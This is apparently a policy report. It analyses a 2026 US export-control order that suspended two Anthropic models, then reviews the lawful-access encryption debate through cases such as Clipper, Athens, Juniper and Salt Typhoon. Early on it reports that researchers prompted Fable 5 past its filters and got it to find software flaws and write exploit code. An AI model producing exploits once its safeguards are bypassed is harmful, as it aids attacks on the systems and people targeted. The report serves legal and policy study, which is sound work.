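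Anthropic's bill protects developers best against an arbitrary refusal, but it protects the public least against a dangerous release because the government would have to prove its case before anything had gone wrong, when evidence is hardest to find. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording. The company also has an interest in a high standard of proof because it lost access to its own market for more than two weeks in June. The three congressional proposals carry the opposite risk, that a regulator could misuse a broad power to block. That risk depends on what reasons the regulator must give and how quickly a court can hear a challenge.

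All of these provisions concern whether a developer may release a model. The problem for the rival security firm and the excluded political party is that someone else received the model first. A law could give a regulator full control over releases and still let developers and officials agree privately on who gets early access. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, whatever legal power it uses. To help the firm and the party, Congress would have to apply the same requirements to early access, and also require published criteria for joining the list and an end date for the partners' head start.

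## Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which normally governs goods, software and technical documents, when it took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. Both models were hosted, and customers used them without receiving a copy, so the order depended on treating the use of a model as an export. No court has decided whether that is right.

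### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable that got past its filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

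Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and calls the order a misunderstanding. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein presents both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

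The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

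On 26 June Lutnick exempted some users of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that it also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline.

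Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick announced that they no longer needed export licences, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos returned more slowly because Anthropic was still working out with the government which other partners could have it. Anthropic had promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep these promises.

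### Exports, deemed exports and releases

In the ordinary legal sense, exporting means sending or taking a controlled item out of the United States. The item can be a machine, a computer program or technical information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

If a company in Ohio gives a Canadian engineer controlled design files, the law treats this as an export to Canada, called a deemed export, even if neither the files nor the engineer leaves Ohio. The rule applies to foreign persons, which for individuals broadly means people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents.

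A deemed export requires a release, which means that the foreign person actually receives controlled technology or source code. An engineer receives a chipmaking machine's technology by reading its design files, but probably not by walking past the machine. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* relies heavily on this explanation.

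BIS usually sets controls by publishing a rule, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately, with no public comment beforehand, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

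Lutnick cited two legal authorities:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a BIS regulation, allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

The regulation is an odd basis for a worldwide order, because it concerns a short list of countries and the letter also covered Canada and Britain. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process in section 4817 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review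 had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

### A Canadian employee in Ohio

Suppose a Canadian on a temporary work visa tests software in Ohio for a company that makes hospital records systems. Suppose also that the 12 June letter is in force but Anthropic has left Fable running. The tester pastes code into Fable and asks it to find faults, and a server in Virginia sends back a paragraph describing one.

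The tester is a foreign person, but the prompt and the answer never left the United States. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence only if it had made a deemed export. Whether it made one depends on what the controlled technology is, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

| What the law controls | Did the tester receive it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No, they stayed on the server | No licence for the tester, but Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the weights would need one |
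| Certain answers | Only if this answer contained controlled information | A licence for some answers |
| Any use of the model | Yes | A licence before the first prompt |

The letter appears to adopt the broadest reading, under which the tester would need a licence for any request, whether for a meeting summary or an exploit. Yet an American at the next desk could ask Fable the same question about the hospital code and read the answer aloud to the tester. If the danger lies in the answer's content, restricting who types the prompt does little to contain it.

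### Whether Anthropic released any technology

Under the rules as BIS had explained them, the tester received no technology from the model itself, because the tester never saw its weights, design or source code. BIS had also said in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June and that companies widely rely on them.

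The government's best reply is that developers can distill a model, which means training another model on its answers. If they can reproduce much of what makes the model valuable by collecting enough answers, giving them those answers might amount to giving them the technology. Anthropic has complained about Chinese developers distilling models, so it cannot easily dismiss the risk.

*Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Object code is the compiled form of a program, which a computer can run but people can barely read. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from it, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer a release of the model.

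This comparison works well for the tester in Ohio but less well for a colleague in Toronto. The exclusion applies to deemed exports, but sending object code out of the country can still be an export, so for the colleague Anthropic would have to rely mainly on the cloud opinions. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, and the tester asked for one. Limiting bulk queries would address the risk of distillation much more directly than banning all use by foreigners.

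The government's theory is also hard to reconcile with an exemption for software that is already widely disseminated. *Harvard Law Review* says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption. The argument would ordinarily be weak, since nobody outside the company has a copy of Fable. But if using the model counts as receiving it, Anthropic had arguably distributed it to a vast number of people before the letter arrived. The argument would not help with Mythos 5, which only a few partners had access to.

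Rozenshtein's theory about answers avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If the controlled item is software for cyberattacks, an answer explaining how to build it might qualify as technology. The paragraph about a fault in the hospital system probably would not, although a working exploit might.

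This is the government's most promising legal theory, but it would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. The letter named two models but did not identify any answers or any controlled items they would help someone make. To justify cutting off all foreign users, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. *Harvard Law Review* also argues that an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

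Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, points out that a hosted model gives users across the border "access to capability rather than possession of technology". This is a good reason for a government to care about access, and also a reason to write a new law, because the existing one deals with possession.

### The Diffusion Rule and the Remote Access Security Act

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed export controls on model weights and capped chip exports to many countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. *Harvard Law Review* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have settled the Ohio case, because the tester never received the weights.

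The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access in addition to exports and transfers. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The law firm noted that BIS did not then consider cloud computing services to be exports.

The U.S. House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, from a different location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If the law treated Fable as a controlled item and the secretary made that finding, the Ohio tester's access would meet the definition because the server is in Virginia, whether or not Anthropic had released anything.

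The bill's supporters were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud. The Senate version, S. 3519, is narrower and concerns cloud infrastructure services, so it might not cover chatbots. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* proposes expanding the definition of those services. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and Mayer Brown takes its existence as a sign that BIS lacked the power it had just used. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes writes into law a power that an agency may already have. In November Commerce issued a regulation restricting China's remote access to advanced computing, which Kurland (2026) discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*.

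Commerce also had a more transparent option than a private letter under its existing rules. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for newly identified items, and state the technical thresholds that concern it. Other developers would then know whether their models were likely to be covered. The control would not by itself make access an export.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

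Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought the question to court before Anthropic did. The American legal-technology company, which has employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law that presidents use to impose sanctions. Hale's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reports that the company also argued in its complaint that no export classification covers models hosted in the cloud.

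The sanctions law offers another possible route to the same result. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the law bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable and its answers are protected as such. Commerce had not cited the law in its letter, so this argument was more useful for blocking that route than for challenging the order itself.

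Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. Spencer Fane represented the company. No court ruled in the case, so Commerce could send a similar letter at any time and a court would have to consider the issue from the beginning. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

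### Whether the order was justified

Making the government's security case, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Sacks said the Amazon technique made a "cyber weapon" operable. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it followed an evaluation of what might happen if the model spread.

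Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the order had no factual basis. The public evidence about the bypass mostly supports him. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and said the Amazon team had asked only what "normal defenders would ask".

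Stamos's verdict is too sweeping if it extends to the underlying model. Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than other models, and Mayer Brown, although sceptical of the order's legal basis, accepts that public evidence supports a concern about foreign military intelligence. But the connection between that ability and the Amazon report is weak, since Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

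How much this matters depends on the standard for imposing a control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two standards. Under an incremental-risk standard, the government asks whether a model gives an adversary something it cannot already get elsewhere. Under a capability-based standard, a dangerous ability is enough to justify a control, even if other models offer the same ability. Hoefer takes the second standard seriously because nobody can take back a capability after it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

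Even the capability-based standard does not explain why Commerce acted against only one company. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. A consistent policy would have covered at least the American ones. Commerce may have had classified evidence that set Anthropic's models apart. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says officials never raised it.

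The remedy also fitted the problem badly. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign spy, so a rule based on nationality would have left American criminals able to exploit the weakness. The new classifier closed the weakness, but it also caused more false alarms in ordinary coding. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for cases like this. One such remedy would have been an order to block the technique by a fixed date, with a suspension if Anthropic failed.

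Anthropic also could not easily have obeyed the order as written. An internet address roughly shows where someone is, but not their citizenship. Based on the address alone, a Canadian in Ohio can't be distinguished from an American there, and an American on holiday in Toronto appears to be foreign. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have had to collect passports or immigration papers from a huge number of users and deal with people who share accounts.

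Business customers are easier to screen, since an employer usually knows which of its staff are foreign. The 26 June exemption removed the need for this screening by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. If the tester's employer had been listed in the annex, the tester could have used Mythos 5 legally. Commerce was in effect granting access based on whether it trusted an organisation rather than on a person's nationality, as developers' own programmes already did.

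### What the shutdown meant for allies

The order made no exception for allied governments or companies. In August, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey pointed out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and public agencies in friendly countries lost access without notice and had no contractual remedy. Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately using a "kill switch" against Europe. That is probably correct, since Americans lost the models too, but a French hospital that can no longer check its software is in the same position whatever Washington intended.

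Woodward and Rogoyski call the danger prospective, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An 18-day outage does little harm to an organisation that has not installed last year's updates. The risk grows as defenders come to depend on AI to find flaws, and as attackers gain models that nobody can switch off.

Few countries can afford to respond by building their own frontier models. The cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a mix of more modest measures.

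Allies could negotiate guarantees of access. These would have to come from the US government, because a guarantee from Anthropic would have been worthless once Commerce ordered the company to stop. Even a government guarantee might contain a national security exception that let the US cut off access just when an ally needed it. A fixed notice period, or an automatic exemption for agencies that defend hospitals and power grids, would be easier to enforce than a general assurance.

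Countries can also run models on their own machines and keep open-weight models as a reserve. In July, a joint British and American assessment found that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe stage of exploitation on any of 41 browser-engine flaws, while the best closed models reached it on about 20. GLM-5.3 has since come much closer to the closed models, which makes the reserve more useful. However, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and an American ally that adopts them may face objections from Washington.

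The remaining proposals are to pool computing and expertise with neighbouring countries, train and retain skilled people, and keep investing in ordinary security. Ordinary security deserves priority because it helps against every attacker and no foreign government can withdraw it. Pooling takes years and requires countries to agree on who gets to use the shared computers in a crisis.

The United States has its own reason to make access more dependable. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that excessive controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and lead other countries to develop alternatives, even inferior ones. Each lost customer also reduces the government's influence, because Commerce can cut off a foreign hospital's access to Fable but not to a model the hospital has already downloaded.

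## The case against lawful access to encrypted systems

Police in many countries want technology companies to be able to decrypt data when a court approves. For about thirty years, many security engineers have replied that any access a company builds for the police will also help thieves and spies. They developed this argument for encrypted calls and messages before anyone applied it to AI, and several failures in those systems help to test it.

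### Three ways to open an encrypted message

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at the two ends of a conversation hold the keys needed to read the messages. If a doctor sends a colleague a patient's scan, for example, the doctor's phone scrambles the image with a key that only the colleague's phone can recover. The messaging company carries the file but cannot read it. If police serve a warrant on the company, it may be able to tell them who wrote to whom and when, but not what the scan shows.

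The oldest lawful-access design is key escrow, in which a third party keeps a key for the police. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, describe a common version:

1. The sender's phone makes a random key and encrypts the message with it.
2. The phone encrypts that key so that only the recipient can recover it.
3. It encrypts the same key again, this time for an escrow agent, and sends both copies with the message.
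4. Police who have a warrant and a copy of the message ask the agent to unlock the second copy of the key.

Key escrow conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of making a new key for each exchange and deleting it afterwards so that a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. An escrow agent's key has to last for years, so anyone who steals it can read every old message they have recorded. Many services also use the temporary key to prove that a message is genuine, so an outsider who obtains it can forge messages as well as read them.

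Another design, the hidden participant, leaves the encryption unchanged and needs no master key. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested it in 2018. In a group chat, the company's servers send each phone the list of members, and each phone encrypts its messages for everyone on the list. Under a lawful order, the company could add a police device to the list and stop the phones from showing it. But the company would have to write software that lets it deceive its users, and an intruder who gained control of that software could join conversations in the same way.

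In on-device scanning, a program checks content before encryption or after decryption, usually by comparing pictures with a list of known child-abuse images, and reports any match. Nobody outside receives a key, but the program checks every user, and whoever controls the list decides what it looks for. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) sets out both sides. In 2021, a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, replies that matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy.

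### The argument in five premises

The case against all three designs comes largely from two reports by overlapping groups of cryptographers. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, answered the Clinton administration's plans for escrow. Most of them came together again for *Keys under doormats* after the FBI's director and the British prime minister called for access to encrypted services. Their argument has five premises:

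1. A privileged route adds ways for the system to fail. Encryption is hard to get right even without one, and engineers cannot easily test a feature that police use in secret.
2. The route cannot tell a rightful user from a thief, a dishonest insider or another government. Anyone who presents the right key or login gets the data.
3. Stored keys and central interfaces attract the strongest attackers, because one theft can open many people's data.
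4. The system is shared, so one failure reaches every user, including people whom nobody suspects of anything.
5. The loss to users exceeds the gain to investigators.

The conclusion is that governments should not require such a route. The first four premises are engineering claims and show only that access has drawbacks. They give a reason to refuse it only when combined with the fifth. The engineers are more careful about the fifth premise than some of their followers. In 1997 they confined themselves to technical questions and wrote that the risks "may ultimately prove unacceptable". In 2015 they accepted that police should be able to carry out lawful surveillance orders, and asked governments to publish concrete technical requirements that outsiders could examine.

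The premises also depend on what the police ask for. The 1997 group was answering a demand for secret access to nearly all encrypted traffic, at any hour and within two hours of a request. An escrow agent would have had to check requests from any of more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies in that time. Slower or narrower access would be safer, and much of the later debate has been about whether it is possible.

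### Clipper and Athens

The US government introduced the Clipper chip in 1993 to provide strong encryption for telephone calls while keeping its own ability to decrypt them. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key. With each call, the chip sent a short extra field containing the call's key in a form the government could unlock, and the receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the field passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, and so make an encrypted call whose key the government could not recover from the field. This was slow but practical because there were only 65,536 possible check values.

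The lawful-access feature caused this failure, since the flaw was in the access field itself. The flaw let callers evade the police but did not let thieves listen to calls. Clipper is therefore good evidence that access makes a system harder to design, even for the NSA, which Abelson and colleagues thought might be the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world. Few people bought the chips before the government abandoned them, so Clipper provides little evidence about the theft of escrowed keys.

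Abelson and colleagues report that the NSA tested telephone switches built to meet government wiretapping requirements and found security problems in all of them. In 2010 an IBM researcher found that Cisco's published design for lawful interception was insecure, and several European carriers had already installed insecure versions.

In Athens, unknown intruders exploited an access feature in Vodafone Greece's network to tap the mobile phones of around 100 people for about ten months in 2004 and 2005. IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007) reports that the targets included the prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers, military and police chiefs, activists and journalists. The intruders had planted about 6,500 lines of code in the company's Ericsson exchanges, according to The Register (2007). Vodafone found out only after it asked Ericsson about problems delivering text messages.

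*Keys under doormats* attributes the Greek wiretapping to the lawful-access interface built into the exchanges. But in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2006), Schneier, a co-author of both reports, quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which only basic parts of the interception feature came preinstalled. Both companies said Vodafone had not bought the extra hardware, software and passwords needed to activate the feature, but the rogue code activated it anyway.

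The intruders used the feature to copy calls, but there is no public evidence that they got in through it. Since they could write thousands of lines of code in Ericsson's specialist programming language, they might have managed to copy calls without it, although they would have had more code to write and more chances of being caught. Vodafone destroyed much of the evidence of how they got in when it erased logs and the rogue software and discarded visitor records at one exchange. Greek regulators fined it €76 million. The case strongly supports the premise that an access route works for anyone who gains control of it, authorised or not. It also shows that leaving a feature unused does not prevent abuse and may make abuse harder to notice, since nobody at Vodafone had reason to check a tapping system the company did not operate.

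### Juniper and Salt Typhoon

In December 2015 the American company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls, which many businesses and governments used to protect their networks. One change added a hidden password that let anyone who knew it log in as an administrator. Another let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic protected by the firewalls.

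The decryption exploited the firewall's random number generator, Dual EC, which the NSA had helped to design and American standards bodies had approved. Dual EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Anyone who chose those points together could know a secret number linking them and use it, with a little of the generator's output, to predict the rest, including the numbers from which the firewall made its keys. Cryptographers had warned of this in 2007. Juniper had substituted a point of its own, but in 2012 intruders exploited the same weakness by replacing Juniper's point with another, presumably one whose secret number they knew.

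Juniper's use of Dual EC was not lawful access in the strict sense, because no law required it and no judge supervised it. Whether the NSA pressed Juniper to adopt it is disputed. The possible back door in Dual EC was necessary for the decryption attack, because the same small change to an ordinary generator would have revealed nothing. The hidden password did not depend on it. Juniper is the best example of somebody else taking over a route that might have served one government, and the takeover affected every customer who installed the altered software.

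In 2024 it became public that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into American telephone carriers. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests.

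Critics of lawful access often cite the carrier break-ins. *The ongoing crypto wars*, by the cryptographer Bart Preneel, lists them under CALEA, alongside the Athens and Juniper cases. Public accounts mostly trace the break-ins to stolen passwords and known flaws in network equipment that carriers had not patched. The hackers would probably have got in without CALEA, and they could have taken call records in any case, because carriers keep those for billing. It is not publicly settled how far the hackers used the wiretap systems to listen to calls.

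Carriers hold the copied surveillance requests, by contrast, only because they conduct wiretaps. A foreign intelligence service that knows whom the FBI is watching can warn its agents. Abelson and colleagues recount an earlier case in which Chinese hackers broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably for the same reason. Both intrusions support the premise that access systems attract strong attackers, and suggest that the police can be among the victims.

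None of these cases involved the theft of a working escrow key for millions of people's messages. As far as is publicly known, no democracy has run such a system on the scale of a modern messaging service. The closest evidence is the theft of other valuable keys. In 2011 attackers stole the seed keys behind the security company RSA's login tokens, and in 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email. These thefts show that companies with strong reasons to guard a key can still lose it, but they are not enough to estimate how often an escrow agent would.

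### How much risk each warrant would buy

The fifth premise depends on that frequency. To use invented figures, suppose that a messaging service has 50 million users, that police obtain 5,000 warrants a year for it, and that a lawful-access route adds some yearly chance of a breach exposing every user. The average number of people exposed each year is then that added chance multiplied by 50 million.

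| Added yearly chance of a total breach | People exposed per year, on average | People exposed per warrant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 100 |

A reasonable person might accept the trade at 0.01% if warrants often stop serious crimes, but it would be much harder to defend at 1%. Nobody has measured the real figure, and averages don't show that the harm would arrive all at once.

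The value of a warrant is just as uncertain. Some suspects leave evidence elsewhere, so police lose little when they cannot read a message. Preneel doubts that access would help against clever criminals and spies, who can choose other software. According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Levy and Robinson expected that criminals would not simply switch services on learning that an access scheme existed. Both claims could be true, since a careful spy will go to some trouble to avoid a service that police can read, while a street dealer may stay with whatever the customers use.

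### The case for warranted access

Governments compare lawful access to an ordinary search warrant. A judge can authorise police to enter a criminal's home, open a parcel or search a car, a British government spokesperson told Martin, and "the online world is no different". James Comey, then director of the FBI, said in a speech that police wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules. Encryption that only the user can open puts evidence beyond the reach of any court. Companies made that change by altering their products, and no legislature voted for it.

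Engineers often answer that police have raised false alarms before. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps, and perhaps none, would be intelligible. *Keys under doormats* points out that surveillance instead became much more effective. This is a fair criticism of the forecast but a weaker one of today's complaint, because end-to-end encryption has since become the default on some of the world's largest messaging services.

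Supporters of access also reply that companies already guard secrets as dangerous as an escrow key, which is harder for the engineers to answer. Apple and Google hold signing keys that let them install new software on a vast number of phones. A thief with one of those keys could do enormous damage, yet nobody proposes to abolish software updates. Supporters infer that a competent company could protect an escrow key too.

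The inference is reasonable up to a point. A company can keep a signing key offline and limit its use to very few people, and outsiders can inspect the updates it signs. Police requests, by contrast, would arrive constantly, in secret and from many agencies. Abelson and colleagues argue that the demand for rapid access would make it impractical to keep keys offline or split them among several holders, the usual protections for very valuable secrets. They also note that the malicious programs Stuxnet and Duqu 2 relied on signing keys issued to legitimate companies. The comparison therefore refutes the claim that any privileged route is intolerable, but not the narrower claim that a route is much riskier when it is used often and in secret than when it is used rarely and open to public inspection.

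Levy and Robinson tried to answer this narrower claim in a 2018 essay that set out six principles. These included transparency and three limits on governments, which should not expect to succeed every time, should not have unfettered access to user data, and should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users. These are real concessions, since a government that can accept occasional failure does not need to weaken every product.

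The hidden participant fits the principle that access should be targeted, because the company would act on one account at a time. But in 2019 Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp joined civil-society groups and security experts in an open letter against it. They objected that phones would have to hide the extra listener, and that users could no longer trust their apps to show who was in a conversation. That looks like a fundamental change in the trust relationship, which the two officials had said a scheme should avoid.

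The US National Academies' report *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) did not take a side. It gave policymakers eight questions to ask about any proposal, including how reliably it would produce readable evidence, how it would affect security and privacy, what it would cost, and how other countries would respond. These questions are useful because "lawful access" covers designs with very different risks, and an answer about one may not apply to another.

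In 2019, a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw little prospect of agreement on access to messages in transit. Its members included former national security officials and Susan Landau, who co-wrote *Keys under doormats*. The group suggested concentrating on data stored on phones that police have seized, but it did not endorse a design for accessing that data.

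If access required the phone itself, a thief with a stolen key could no longer read 50 million people's messages from another continent, but would have to get hold of their phones one by one. This would protect people less against governments, which can seize phones at a border. *Keys under doormats* raises other difficulties: a manufacturer would have to recognise genuine requests from thousands of agencies, confirm that an agency lawfully held the phone, and keep the unlocking keys safe for years. Access limited to seized phones is still the most promising basis for a compromise, because a failure would spread slowly.

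### Lawful hacking

Police can also get into devices through security flaws that already exist. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting, then dropped the case after an outside party found a way in. Several of the engineers who oppose built-in access, including Blaze and Landau, have argued for this kind of lawful hacking under a warrant. It adds no new weakness to anyone's device, and its cost gives police a reason to save it for serious cases.

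Lawful hacking has drawbacks too. An agency that relies on a flaw has a reason not to tell the manufacturer about it, which leaves every other user exposed. In 2017 criminals or state hackers used a leaked NSA exploit to spread the WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals across England. Police also cannot count on having a working exploit when they need one, and small forces may not be able to afford any. AI that finds flaws could make lawful hacking cheaper, but it also helps manufacturers fix the flaws that police depend on.

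### Britain's order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even when it receives a lawful request. The British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting from British users. The terms of the notice are still secret, but Martin writes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the setting.

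For almost two years the government refused to confirm that the notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed it and rejected the claim that doing so would damage national security. The tribunal had reason to reject that claim, since President Trump and other American politicians had already discussed the notice in public. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes the complaint that the organisation filed in March 2025 with three others, including the rights group Liberty. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear the main arguments in the first half of 2027.

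The result broadly fits the premise about shared systems. Apple removed a protection from a whole country, though it is not publicly known to have built a new back door. People in Britain who are not under investigation can therefore no longer keep the keys to those backups away from Apple or from an intruder in Apple's systems. But users outside Britain could still turn the setting on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The setting was also optional, so people in Britain who had never used it lost only the chance to do so.

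The British government stresses that it never has direct access to a company's systems or data. This makes abuse by officials harder, but it does not stop a thief who breaks into the company. If Apple keeps the ability to read data for Britain, Britain also cannot stop other governments from demanding that Apple use that ability for them. China's counter-terrorism law already requires internet providers to give the authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption.

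### Europe steps back and Canada moves ahead

The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse, which opponents call Chat Control, would have allowed orders to scan encrypted messages. Negotiators have since provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from the text. In July 2026 the EU adopted interim rules that let companies voluntarily scan messages until 3 April 2028, but these also exclude end-to-end encrypted content. The news site netzpolitik.org infers that the proposed permanent law would not cover scanning on the device either.

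The remaining dispute is about messages that companies can already read. At least nine governments want to let companies look for known images, new images and adults grooming children, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to specific suspects and known images, and to require approval in advance. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth round of political talks ended in late September without agreement on scanning private chats. Another round is due on 8 December. The exclusion of encrypted content could still change before the text is final, but France has described it as a concession by governments to the Parliament.

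Canada's Bill C-22 would let the cabinet require "core providers" to build and maintain ways for authorised people to obtain information, and let a minister impose the same duties on any electronic service provider. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) points out that these duties could apply to small developers and open-source projects as well as Apple or Google.

According to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), a provider may refuse an order if complying would introduce a "systemic vulnerability", and the government therefore maintains that the bill requires no back doors. By including this exemption, the government concedes much of the engineers' case, since it accepts that some forms of access endanger everyone. The exemption's value depends on how broadly "systemic vulnerability" is defined. Lyn and colleagues think the bill may protect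 end-to-end encryption but gives little assurance for the encryption between a browser and a website, so an order could expose the full content of the pages people visit.

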